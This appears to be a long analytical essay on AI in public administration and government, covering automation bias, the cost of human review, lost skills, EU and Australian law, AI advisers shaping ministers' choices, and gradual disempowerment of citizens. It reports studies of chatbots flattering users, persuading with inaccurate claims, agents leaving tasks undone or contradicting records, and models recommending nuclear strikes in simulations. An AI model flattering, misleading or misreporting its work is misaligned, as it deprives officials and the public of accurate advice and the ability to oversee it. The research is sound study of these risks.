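The Dutch results are good evidence that officials don't trust advice just because it comes from a machine. But the results come from comparing an algorithm with a human adviser, so they don't show whether officials catch an algorithm's mistakes. An official could be equally gullible towards both.

Most of this research used scores or short recommendations. Chatbots built on large language models can also argue for their answers, and recent experiments suggest that this makes their errors more persuasive. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School gave people reasoning puzzles and a chatbot that was sometimes confidently wrong. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) reports that people who consulted the chatbot did 25 percentage points better than people without AI when it was right, and 15 points worse when it was wrong.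 They also became more confident, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. In one experiment with 359 participants, people followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time, Futurism's *Just Giving Up* reported. They noticed some of the errors, but too few for their review to be a strong safeguard.

PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes a study in which people who trusted AI more were more likely to accept its errors, while people who enjoy thinking hard were better at resisting them. Immediate feedback and incentives for accuracy also helped people resist errors a lot.

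Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) looked at feedback more closely in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an assistant instructed to argue either only for correct answers or only for wrong ones. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, they came to rely on the always-right assistant 67% of the time and on the always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the always-wrong assistant still persuaded them 48% of the time, and the always-right one did no better, at 38%.

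That is a problem for casework, because officials often get little feedback. A caseworker who wrongly refuses a disabled man's claim may never hear of him again if he doesn't appeal. A tax inspector who wrongly clears a company will probably not hear about the mistake either. These officials are more like the participants who never learned the right answers, although their training should give them some advantage over undergraduates answering physics questions.

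In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles non-profits who help people apply for food stamps, the American benefit for buying groceries. Each caseworker answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the programme's rules. Some worked alone, and others saw chatbot suggestions whose accuracy the researchers varied from 53% to 100%.

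Caseworkers without a chatbot answered 49% of questions correctly. Those with a chatbot that was at least 96% accurate answered 76% correctly, and even the worst chatbots raised scores a little on average. On the hardest questions, a correct suggestion raised accuracy from 22% to 68%. An agency that withheld such a tool from its staff would be giving many people bad advice.

However, the caseworkers did poorly as a check on the machine. On easy questions, a wrong suggestion cut their accuracy by about two-thirds. Their impression of their chatbot's quality barely correlated with its actual quality (0.04, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match). They said they followed its suggestions about 70% of the time, with similar rates for good and bad chatbots.

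They also rejected a lot of good advice. People with an almost perfect chatbot would have scored at least 96% if they had accepted all its advice, but they scored 76%. Gosciak and colleagues call this an "underreliance plateau". It seriously weakens the case for human review based on accuracy alone, because a reviewer who can't tell good output from bad will reject some of each. The better argument for review is that people can notice when the system has changed or when its aims are wrong, which a test with a fixed answer key can't measure.

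The experiment is a limited guide to how government officials would perform, because these caseworkers advise applicants rather than decide who qualifies, and the researchers asked them not to consult manuals or search engines. Officials who can check the rules might catch more errors, though a backlog of cases might lead them to catch fewer.

Results also differ by task. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) tested public-sector staff on finding information in complex documents and on analysing data, and recommends that organisations decide task by task where to use AI. A blanket rule that a person must review everything will therefore lead to too much checking on some tasks and too little on others.

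AI agents make errors that are hard to detect from their output. *Read and Ignore* (2026) gave agents brief, open-ended instructions in four simulated public-service settings, including a city's budget process. The agents rarely acted outside their mandate, but they more often left work undone or produced documents that contradicted the records. When a summary covers only 30 of 34 residents' budget proposals, the official approving it cannot tell from the summary that four are missing.

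### What it costs to check

Decision-makers can be asked to approve far more than they have the time and resources to check. This difference is sometimes called the verification gap.

If an agency's software makes a million decisions a year and an official spends 20 minutes reviewing each one, the agency needs about 333,000 hours of review, or about 208 full-time reviewers working 1,600 hours a year. At one minute per decision, it needs about 10. A finance ministry will see the shorter review as a saving of 198 salaries, and officially a human will still approve every decision.

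Suppose the software gets 2% of decisions wrong, which is 20,000 a year. If the one-minute reviewers catch 30% of these errors, they correct 6,000 and miss 14,000. Suppose reviewers with 20 minutes would catch 80%, or 16,000. The 198 extra people would then prevent another 10,000 wrong decisions, each taking about 32 hours of additional work. That is far too much work for a parking permit, but it would be easily justified if the error would otherwise make a family lose its home.

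Reviewers can also introduce errors. If they wrongly overturn 1% of the 980,000 correct decisions, they create 9,800 new errors, more than the 6,000 they fixed. In this example, review adds more errors than it removes once reviewers wrongly overturn more than about 0.6% of the correct decisions. The Los Angeles caseworkers rejected good advice far more often than that.

The agency could instead have its ten reviewers spend 20 minutes on each of about 50,000 cases. If it picked those cases at random, they would contain about 1,000 errors, and reviewers would catch 800. If it could pick 50,000 cases that included half of all the errors, reviewers would catch 8,000, ten times as many, with the same skill and effort.

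*Beyond accuracy* (2026) makes a similar point from a small experiment that tested one model on one document classification task. It argues that appointing competent reviewers is not enough, because oversight also depends on which outputs reach them. If the software chooses the cases for review, for instance by passing on those in which it has low confidence, people will rarely see the errors it makes with high confidence. Checking some cases at random is the obvious protection, though it finds fewer errors per hour.

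Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, told a conference in Washington in October 2026 that always keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because cuts had left the department without the staff and contractors to do it. He wants AI agents to do the work and then report back, according to *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026).

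Rojas would limit agents to "minimal privileges, minimal role". He would let them run without a person only in an agency that has a strong framework for managing risk, has analysed its networks and keeps a well-protected buffer zone between its internal systems and the outside world. The agency would also monitor the networks and tools continuously. He called for national rules on AI as well.

These limits are sensible for computer security, which is Rojas's job, and they would reduce the harm a faulty or hijacked agent could do. They would do much less to reveal ordinary mistakes. An agent with the right access could deny an eligible farmer a loan without breaking any security rule, and a network monitor would detect nothing unusual.

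At the same event, Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, argued instead for keeping humans in the loop. He compared using AI to giving a gun to a child, because the adult remains responsible for what happens. That is a good argument about who is to blame, but making someone responsible doesn't ensure that there are enough people to review the decisions. Rojas is surely right that agencies can't cut reviewers and still keep humans in the loop. An agency that has fewer reviewers while its software makes more decisions has less oversight, whatever its policy says.

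### Lost skills

Delegation becomes harder to reverse as the people who used to do the work leave or get out of practice. Before automation, staff at the Dutch traffic agencies needed considerable legal expertise because every violation called for a legal judgement. Bovens and Zouridis found that afterwards the remaining staff entered data, verified addresses and dealt with payments the computer could not process. The hundreds of case managers who once handled student grants had gone too. The agencies could not easily have returned to judging each case, because they no longer employed people who knew how.

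Staff who stay may also lose some of their skill. Four Polish clinics introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel during colonoscopies. Before that, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in about 28% of examinations. Afterwards, they found one in about 22% of the examinations they did without AI. The 2025 study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so differences in patients or workload may explain part of the drop. There is much less direct evidence about officials, but the comparison is still useful because the doctors were experienced and the change took only months.

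Losing expertise makes it harder for officials to check a machine's work, as well as to take that work back. Gosciak and colleagues suggest that caseworkers accept a chatbot's wrong advice partly because they aren't confident enough in their own knowledge to overrule it. Officials who have stopped assessing claims will presumably become even less confident. Keeping long-serving staff may not solve this, since years of experience were only weakly linked to better scores in their experiment. Trainees face a different problem, because they usually learn on simple cases, which agencies automate first.

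People lose skills all the time and are often better off. Few tax offices could go back to paper ledgers, but nobody thinks governments have lost control by using spreadsheets. An agency that gives up arithmetic loses little, because its staff still know roughly what the answer should be and any computer can redo the sum. Giving up the judgement that tells an official whether a disabled claimant can really work is more dangerous, because officials need that same judgement to see that the software has got it wrong.

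The time needed to rebuild a workforce is easy to underestimate. If the agency in the earlier example wanted to make its million decisions by hand, and each took an hour, it would need 625 trained people. If it had kept only its 10 reviewers and could train 100 people a year, reaching that number would take more than six years, even if nobody left. A minister could legally switch the system off tomorrow, but in practice would have to wait until after the next election for enough staff to replace it.

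The Dutch government, for example, ended the wrongful recoveries fairly quickly, but people had to go through old files one at a time to work out what it owed each family. That work was still going on years after the cabinet resigned.

### What the law requires

Law can protect human control by requiring a person to take part in a decision, or by letting people challenge it afterwards. Both protections depend on what counts as a decision, which is not always obvious.

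In December 2014, an Australian taxpayer called Pintarich received a letter from the tax office. An official had entered some details into a computer system that generated letters from templates. The letter appeared to say that a lump sum of about A$839,000 would settle his debt, including interest. He paid, but the tax office then told him that the letter was a mistake and that he still owed interest.

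In 2018 the Federal Court of Australia ruled against him by two judges to one. The majority held that a decision normally requires a person to reach a conclusion through a mental process, as well as some outward expression of that conclusion. The official had never decided to cancel the interest, so the letter did not record a decision. The dissenting judge, Duncan Kerr, thought the idea of a decision had to keep up with technology, since automated systems now produce many outcomes without any mental process.

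Under the ruling, a machine cannot commit the government to something that no official intended, which should appeal to people worried about control. But a person may also rely on an official letter and then find that legally nobody decided anything. The same reasoning could make harmful automated outcomes harder to challenge in court, because courts often review "decisions". Some Australian laws avoid the problem by treating a computer's output as the decision of the responsible official. The citizen then has somebody to sue, though the official may know nothing about the case. When ministers sign what software has drafted, there is a similar danger that a text will take effect without anyone having really decided on it.

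In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions exist for contracts, explicit consent and cases authorised by national or EU law. Under the first two, people can give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. A law that authorises the automation, which is the usual route for a public body, must contain its own suitable safeguards.

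Green shows how token human review can take a decision outside Article 22, which covers only decisions made entirely by automated means. European regulators have tried to prevent this by saying that the reviewer must have real authority and competence to change the outcome. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice also ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. This makes it harder to avoid the rule by having a person give final approval. It is still hard for a citizen to prove how much an official relied on a score, and the official may not know either.

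Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is more detailed. It covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, including many used to decide on public benefits. Developers must build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to understand their abilities and limits, interpret their output, override them and stop them. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

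These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that the European Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026 postpones them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as benefits. The original Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older high-risk systems comply, so some systems that already affect citizens may be among the last to meet the new standard.

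Article 14 covers much of the four-part test for effective control, requiring that people be able to understand, overrule and stop a system. It does not require that the work be able to continue after they stop the system, and it sets no minimum review time or minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. The agency with ten reviewers could give each of them training, a clear screen and a stop button and still leave them one minute per case.

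## Can AI advisers govern while ministers still sign?

AI advisers could in principle decide much of what a government does while ministers still sign every document, because whoever picks the facts and writes the options has often made most of the decision. In experiments, language models change people's political views, flatter their users and sometimes reverse their advice when the wording of a question changes slightly. But nobody has yet documented a minister losing control of policy this way. The same tools could also help ministers check what their departments tell them.

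*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how AI advisers could govern while ministers still sign. Xuechen Niu, of Northern Arizona University, distinguishes *auctoritas* (roughly, formal authority), the right to make the final decision, from *potestas* (roughly, effective control), the capacity to process the information behind it. Chinese emperors always had *auctoritas*, but none could read every report from such a large territory, so they depended on people who sorted the reports and drafted replies. Over time those people gained power that no law had given them.

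Niu thinks AI could play the chancellor's part. The "chancellor" would usually be several linked programs that find, rank and summarise documents and draft a decision. Ministers would accept the arrangement willingly to get through their work, so no one would have to seize power.

### Three Chinese precedents

In 207 BCE Zhao Gao, chancellor to the second Qin emperor, was planning a revolt and wanted to know which officials would oppose him. He brought a deer to court and called it a horse. The emperor laughed and asked whether he was mistaken. Some officials kept quiet, some agreed that it was a horse, and some said it was a deer. Zhao Gao later prosecuted those who had called it a deer. Every official could see what the animal was, but they now knew that contradicting him was dangerous, and the emperor could no longer rely on them for honest reports.

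Niu compares this to flattery by language models, which researchers call sycophancy. Developers often train chatbots on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which they will prefer, and developers then train the chatbot to give answers that the second model scores highly. If people prefer answers that agree with them, the chatbot learns to agree.

The comparison is loose. The Qin officials flattered the chancellor at the emperor's expense. A chatbot is more like an ordinary courtier, because it flatters the minister, who is in the emperor's position. Unlike the emperor, she also has an easy remedy, which is to ask her question without revealing what she thinks.

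The second precedent comes from the Tang dynasty. After the An Lushan rebellion of 755 to 763, emperors needed to get orders to their military commanders quickly. The regular civil service was slow, so the emperors turned to palace eunuchs, who became known as commissioners for privy affairs. The commissioners started as messengers, then began to decide which reports the emperor saw first. This let them influence his decisions without forging anything. If they brought him news of a famine after he had approved a military campaign, he couldn't consider the famine when making that decision.

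The AI counterpart is the search step that many systems use to answer questions. In this method, called retrieval-augmented generation, a system first looks for relevant documents and then writes an answer from them. The software turns the question and each document into lists of numbers, measures how similar the lists are, and passes only the closest matches to the language model. A minister who reads the answer doesn't see the documents the software left out.

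However, by the end of the eighth century the eunuchs commanded the palace army as well as controlling the queue, and they went on to install and remove emperors. A ranking program could still distort decisions, but it has no soldiers, so a minister who noticed would find it much easier to replace.

The Ming example is the closest to a modern minister's office. In 1380 the first Ming emperor abolished the post of chief minister to hold all executive power himself, which left him with far more paperwork than one person could handle. His successors came to rely on grand secretaries, who attached a slip with a suggested reply to each incoming document. Only the emperor could approve the reply, which he did in red ink. The dynasty's official history records that "whatever the Cabinet proposes, the Emperor approves". Some emperors even let eunuchs write the red-ink approvals for them.

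Niu compares the slips to drafts written by AI. Approving a draft takes one stroke of the pen, while rejecting it means working through the reasons again and writing something else. A fluent draft can also look more reliable than it is. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in a New York federal court, a lawyer filed a brief citing precedents that ChatGPT had invented. The brief looked like competent legal work, and checking the citations would have taken much longer than accepting them.

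### The verification gap

In all three cases the ruler faced a verification gap, meaning he could have checked but rarely did because checking took too much effort. Niu treats relying on the draft as a rational response to this gap, not as laziness.

A simple calculation shows why. Let p be the chance that a draft contains a serious mistake, d the chance that a check would find it, L the loss if it goes through, and c the cost of checking. A check is worth making when

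p × d × L > c.

Suppose a serious mistake would cost £10 million, and a check costs £5,000 in staff time and catches half of such mistakes. If one draft in a hundred has a serious mistake, each check saves £50,000 on average and is worthwhile. If the system improves until only one draft in ten thousand has one, a check saves £500 on average, which is less than it costs, so a sensible minister stops checking.

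That is fine as long as she is right about p. But she learned p by checking, and once she stops she won't notice if it rises, for example because the supplier has updated the model. The calculation also treats each draft separately. A slight preference for building roads over maintaining them might do little harm in any one draft, and a single check probably wouldn't reveal it, but over a thousand drafts it might change a country's roads.

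### Fewer recorded failures

Niu also used data to test one implication of the argument. If digital administration absorbs failures before the public hears about them, a country should have fewer publicly known AI failures as its government becomes more digitised.

The test covered ten advanced industrial democracies from 2016 to 2024. Its count of failures came from the AI Incident Database, which collects cases from the press and other public sources, and its measure of digitisation was the United Nations' Online Service Index, which runs from 0 to 1. The test compared each country with itself over time, so lasting differences between countries, such as how many journalists they have, should not affect the result.

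| Outcome | Estimate | Standard error | Observations | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any recorded incident that year (linear model) | −1.004 | 0.498 | 80 | 10 |
| Any recorded incident that year (conditional logit) | −6.337 | 3.190 | 48 | 6 |
| Incidents per million people (logarithm) | −0.018 | 0.124 | 80 | 10 |

In the linear model, when a country's index rose by 0.1, its chance of having any recorded incident the next year was about 10 percentage points lower. With only ten countries, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 21 points lower to 1 point higher, so the result is also compatible with no effect. In the logit model, the odds of a recorded incident were nearly 50% lower after the same rise. This estimate is statistically significant at the 5% level, but it is based on only six countries, because the model must exclude any country that had incidents in every year or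 in none.

The last row suggests that digitisation makes no difference to the number of incidents once any have become public. Niu sees this as a sign that digital government affects whether failures surface, not how many there are. But the estimate uses all 80 observations, including some years without a recorded incident, although the description of the method suggests that it is restricted to years that had one.

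There are other reasons for doubt. The UN publishes its index only every two years, so about half of the annual values are not new measurements. The incident database also covers private companies, and a government with good online services has no obvious way to hide a crash by a self-driving car.

A much larger sample would not solve a more basic problem, which Niu acknowledges. The number of recorded failures depends on both how many happen and what share become public. If one country has 100 failures and 10% reach the newspapers, and another has 20 and half do, both have ten on record. Niu points out that Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal grew for years in highly digitised states. These cases prove that serious harm can exist where few failures are recorded, but not that it usually does. To find out how often it does, someone would have to audit a random sample of decisions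 and count the errors, including those nobody had complained about.

### Leaders who consult chatbots

In August 2025, Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said he used AI "quite often" to get a second opinion. According to *AI in government?* (Danh, 2025), he would ask what others had done and whether the government should "think the complete opposite". He used ChatGPT and a French service, and said other cabinet members used AI in their daily work. After critics objected, his spokesperson replied that no sensitive information went into the tools (UNN, *We didn't vote for ChatGPT*). That reply addresses the risk of leaks, but not how the AI's answers might influence his decisions.

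Other known uses are more modest. The British minister Peter Kyle asked ChatGPT for advice and definitions of terms such as "quantum" and "antimatter". Two experts were surprised by how good the definition of "quantum" was, according to a New Scientist report quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. In November 2026 a photographer caught an aide to Prime Minister Andy Burnham asking ChatGPT to make a speech "a little more emotive". Downing Street replied that Burnham writes "most of his own speeches" (Lloyd, 2026, *No 10 says PM writes ‘most of his own speeches’*) and that nobody had used the suggestions (EconoTimes, 2026, *Downing Street Says Aide Sought ChatGPT Feedback on Speech Draft*).

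In October 2026, Democratic lawmakers in the United States questioned President Trump's reported reliance on a privately controlled chatbot in foreign policy and warned that its answers could be inaccurate or manipulated (Digital Journal, *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?*, 2026).

Some governments have set limits. Irish departments say civil servants may use certain AI tools, but not to generate answers for members of parliament or the media (Hosford, 2026, *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs*). Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet has promised that AI will not be the final decision-maker on government advice and services (APS AI Tracker, *Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet*). The Irish rule is more useful here because it covers drafting. A rule like Australia's would not have limited the Ming secretaries, who were never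 the final decision-makers.

None of these reports shows that a chatbot changed a decision, and most such uses leave no public trace. Experiments on other people are therefore the best available evidence of how much influence the advice could have.

### Persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement out of 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a set position, and then rated their agreement again. The statements covered 707 issues.

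The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Talking with GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more than reading a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. After a month, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect on opinions remained.

Facts persuaded people more than psychological techniques did. Models told to use facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for those told only to be as persuasive as they could. Telling models to appeal to a person's moral values was less effective than just telling them to be persuasive, and tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point.

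Overall, 81% of the models' factual claims were accurate. But when a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to persuade people with information, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. False claims did not seem to persuade people better than true ones. The most persuasive models made many claims, and more of those claims were wrong.

This matters for ministers because a briefing is mostly a collection of facts, and a long one is hard to check. However, Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants and told the models to persuade them, whereas a government would not normally tell a briefing tool to persuade ministers. Ministers also hear from officials, party colleagues and lobbyists who will argue the other side, often on the same day.

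Newer models appear to be more persuasive than political advertising. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people. Talking to a chatbot raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state rate at state colleges by about 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. But the video lasted a minute at most, while a typical chat ran to seven turns and more than 600 words from the chatbot, so the extra time may explain part of the gap.

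Chen and colleagues also found that Anthropic's Claude models persuaded people most and xAI's Grok least. Instructions to use information made Claude and Grok more persuasive but GPT models much less so. A government that changed supplier might therefore unintentionally change how strongly AI advice influences its ministers.

### Flattery

An AI adviser can persuade a minister to change the direction of policy. If it flatters her instead, she still sets the direction but doesn't get the warnings she needs. A transport minister who is keen on a new airport would still get it, but would learn that the ground was unstable only after construction had begun.

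Models sometimes agree with a user's opinion even when it is plainly wrong, as Sharma and colleagues showed in 2023. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) examined how this affects people. Participants discussed personal conflicts with chatbots, and those who used a flattering one became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the flattering chatbots as better and more trustworthy, and were more willing to use them again. If ministers react the same way, asking them which assistant they find most helpful would be a poor way to choose one.

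Flattery is harder to detect in policy advice than in arithmetic because there is often no correct answer to compare the advice with. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) offers a questionnaire that people and AI systems can use to rate conversations in such cases. In its four studies, people liked excitement about their ideas, which is one part of flattery, but did not like obsequiousness. A system could therefore drop the grovelling tone that users complain about but still mislead them with its enthusiasm.

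### Advice in a crisis

Leaders have the least time to check advice during a war or a nuclear standoff. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three AI models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both sides chose at the same time from actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the simulation randomly made its chosen action more extreme, as an accident might. No model picked any of the eight options that involved giving something up, even when losing badly.

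Deadlines seemed to make GPT-5.2 much more likely to use tactical nuclear weapons. It used them in 17% of open-ended games but in every game with a time limit. Payne notes that the games with deadlines also had different stories, which may have contributed. Still, an official who had tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended crises would have thought it far more cautious than it was under a deadline.

These models played leaders, not advisers, and no people played the same games for comparison. Real leaders have also had reasons for restraint that a model in a game lacks, such as families in the target cities.

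Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, had nine models each advise a nuclear-armed country on the last move of a contest against an opponent that could not retaliate. Launching guaranteed victory under the rules. Touchent told the models that their leaders expected to win. The instructions did not mention civilians.

In one version, the country was already certain to win, so a strike was unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still recommended one in 40% of runs in English but in none of the runs in Japanese, although the facts of the case were identical in every run. Telling it to do all its reasoning in English raised the English figure to 93%. When it got the same English prompt but had to reason in Japanese, it recommended a strike in 37% of runs.

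The experiment is weak evidence of what a model would tell a real president. Touchent presented the decision as a board game because several models refused to answer a direct question about nuclear use, and a player who launches in such a game is following the rules. More usefully, the experiment showed that an instruction about language, which an engineer might add for convenience, could more than double how often a model recommended a strike, and a leader who read only the final advice would not know the instruction had this effect.

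### The missing fourth option

An environment minister has to protect a town from flooding. Her department's AI system searches 900 documents, reads the 20 most relevant and gives her three options:

| Option | Cost | Damage prevented | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a river wall | £90 million | £140 million | £50 million |
| Dig a relief channel | £160 million | £200 million | £40 million |
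| Repair the existing banks | £10 million | £15 million | £5 million |

She chooses the wall. She doesn't know that the archive also contains a study of paying upstream farmers to let their fields flood. The scheme would cost £40 million and prevent £130 million of damage, a net benefit of £90 million.

The search step explains the omission. Suppose the software describes each text with two numbers, one for how much it concerns construction and one for how much it concerns farming. (Real systems use hundreds or thousands of numbers, most with no simple meaning.) The software represents the minister's query, "flood defences", as (1, 0), a report on river walls as (12, 5) and the farming study as (3, 4). Drawn as arrows on a graph, these have lengths 1, 13 and 5. A common measure of similarity, the cosine, multiplies the matching numbers of two arrows, adds the results and divides by both lengths.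 The wall report scores 12/13, or 0.92, and the farming study scores 3/5, or 0.6. If the twentieth-ranked document scores 0.7, the system never reads the study.

The system could make things worse by flattering the minister and drafting her letters. If she had praised strong walls in a speech, it might list the wall first and describe it more warmly than the other options. It would probably attach a letter approving the wall, ready to sign, and she would have to ask for a different letter to choose anything else.

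Every statement in the briefing was true, and accountants checking its figures would have found no errors. The minister chose freely among three options, but what the briefing left out cost the public £40 million.

One such mistake would not mean the government had lost control. An engineer could find out why the study was missing and widen the search, and the next minister could still pay the farmers. Control would be in doubt if the system left out the same kind of option year after year and nobody inside or outside the department could discover the omission. That could happen without any intention to mislead. Deliberate deception would be a separate danger.

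### Checking the department

A human official could easily have left out the farmers too, perhaps because the money would have come from another department's budget. All three of Niu's precedents are about human advisers, who are also harder to test than software. The disadvantage of AI is that a single system serving every department has the same blind spots everywhere, whereas ten officials have different ones.

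Using several systems would help if they fail independently. If each of three has a 30% chance of missing the farming study, all three will miss it only 2.7% of the time. But if they all work from the department's list of 20 documents, they will all miss it every time. Models from different companies may also share tendencies. In Touchent's experiment, five of the nine models recommended a launch in most runs of every version, so a majority vote would generally have favoured a nuclear strike. Claude Opus 4.6, however, never recommended a strike in English unless its side was losing. A leader would have good reason to stop and ask why the models disagreed, so it is more useful to check several models for disagreement than to follow their majority vote.

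AI could also give a minister a way to examine her own department's work, which most ministers have never had. She could ask a system to compare a briefing with the studies it cites, list the figures that don't match and make the case for an option the officials rejected. Kristersson's question about thinking the complete opposite was a simple version of this.

In the earlier example of Aghion and Tirole's model, the department made the real choice 81% of the time. If AI let the minister master three questions in ten instead of one, that share would fall to 63%. She would still depend on her officials for most decisions, but they would know she might catch them out.

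From the late seventeenth century, China's Qing emperors told selected officials to send them sealed reports that bypassed the secretaries, so that they could compare these with the reports the secretaries handled. An AI system can give a minister a second account only if it has its own access to the evidence. If the department used the same model and files to write its briefing, the minister's check would probably repeat the briefing's mistakes.

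## Could a state drift out of human hands without any AI seeking power?

A state could gradually stop serving its citizens without any AI system seeking power, because AI could do much of the work that governments now need people to do. Whether ministers and officials would lose control in the same way is less clear. They would do so only if they depended on systems that served the institution rather than its leaders, or if they faced such fierce competition that they dared not use the control they had. No state has yet run mostly without human labour, so the evidence comes from history and comparisons with other kinds of state.

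### Why states need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, made the best-known version of this argument. They call a state "aligned" if it broadly gives people what they want, a term that researchers usually apply to AI systems. Their case about states has four main premises:

1. States serve people partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials.
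2. AI could remove most of that need.
3. Rivalry with other states, lower costs and the wish for tighter control push governments to use AI in people's place.
4. Elections and courts may not be enough to keep a state serving people it no longer needs.

If all four are true, a state could drift away from its citizens' interests even though every AI system in it did as instructed.

The first premise is about a kind of influence that people rarely notice they have. Besides choosing their government, they influence it because it needs them. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of the paper's authors, told the podcast 80,000 Hours in January 2026 that "life can only get so bad when you're needed". A government that relies on income tax, for example, wants its people healthy and skilled enough to earn, whoever wins the election. Kulveit and colleagues give the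 examples of South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments had to invest in education and the rule of law, and democracy followed about two generations later. Governments also have to avoid mistreating the groups from which they recruit soldiers and police, because those recruits might refuse orders or stand aside during a revolt.

Taxes show how AI could weaken this influence. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, cite a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a government can raise by taxing labour, as a share of national income:

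(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how strongly taxable earnings respond to tax. Labour now receives about 60% of US national income, so α is about 0.4. If ε is 0.5, the government could raise at most 46% of national income this way. If AI did most of the work and α rose to 0.9, the limit would fall below 10%. A finance minister would then have much less reason to care whether people were fit to work.

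AI could also replace soldiers and police officers, and help a government predict and stop protests. It could draft and interpret laws so complicated that people would need AI to understand them.

The drift could begin while people still have their jobs. *Who's in Charge?*, a 2026 study of how people use chatbots, suggests that people will probably compete with human-AI teams before they compete with AI agents alone. If those teams work faster but their output reflects human values less well, important work could move away from what people want even with people still involved.

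The fourth premise is the hardest to test, because elections and courts have always relied on people to carry out their decisions. A judge can order a prisoner's release, but someone has to open the cell. The Soviet constitution of 1936 guaranteed freedom of speech while Stalin's purges were getting under way, so writing rights down is not enough to protect them. But this example does not prove that courts and elections would fail in a country where they work well today.

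### How far the comparison with oil states goes

Kulveit and colleagues compare a state run on AI to a rentier state, which lives mainly on income that doesn't come from its citizens' work, such as oil revenue. A rentier government does not need to tax people much, so they have less reason to demand a say. It can also use the money to keep the army and powerful families loyal. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) develops the comparison and lists Venezuela, Saudi Arabia, Norway and Oman as examples.

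Oil does not determine how a government treats its people, as Norway shows. Raw materials made up 62% of Norway's exports around 2010, compared with 50% of Russia's, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2017). The figure was 66% for Botswana, which exports diamonds. In 2024, voters there removed the party that had governed since independence. Export shares are only a rough guide, because the theory is about government revenue. Norway had a working parliament and civil service long before it found oil in 1969, and it kept taxing its citizens afterwards. Countries that already have strong institutions may have a good chance of keeping them.

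The economic case against oil is also weaker than people often assume. *Is the US Falling Victim to the Resource Curse* (Frankel, 2026) argues that experience in the United States, Australia, Chile and Norway does not support the claim that growing oil and gas production crowds out manufacturing. But this evidence does little to answer Kulveit and colleagues' argument, because a country can grow richer while its citizens lose political influence.

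AI could make a government even less dependent on its people's labor than oil does. An oil state still needs workers to pump the oil and soldiers to protect the government. The Shah of Iran had enormous oil revenues, but strikes by oil workers crippled his government in 1978, and it fell in February 1979 when the army declared itself neutral. A government with automated industry and security forces might not need those workers or soldiers.

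In another respect, the comparison with oil fits most countries badly. Oil stays in the ground where the state can tax it, but AI companies can record their profits in low-tax countries, as Irwin and colleagues point out. Most of the leading companies are in the United States or China. A country such as Portugal might lose income tax without gaining much revenue from AI, which would leave its government poor and still dependent on its people.

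Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on AI use to protect public revenue. At a rate of 10%, a government would receive ten cents for every dollar that customers in its country spent on AI output. This would help Portugal pay for its hospitals, but it would not restore the old relationship between taxpayer and state, because AI would still fund the government instead of citizens' work. The government would at least need customers who could afford AI services. Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass such taxes early, before they lose the incentive.

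### Living well without a say

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer and safer than ever but have less and less influence. Crime falls, public services improve and elections continue, but politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law means. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to keep basic freedoms or even to feed themselves. AI-run industries might outbid them for land and energy, or the state might treat human decisions as a security risk.

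Relative disempowerment is easier to believe, because people could accept each step for good reasons. It is also harder to campaign against, because someone whose tax return takes five minutes and whose street is safe may not care that their member of parliament can no longer explain the tax code.

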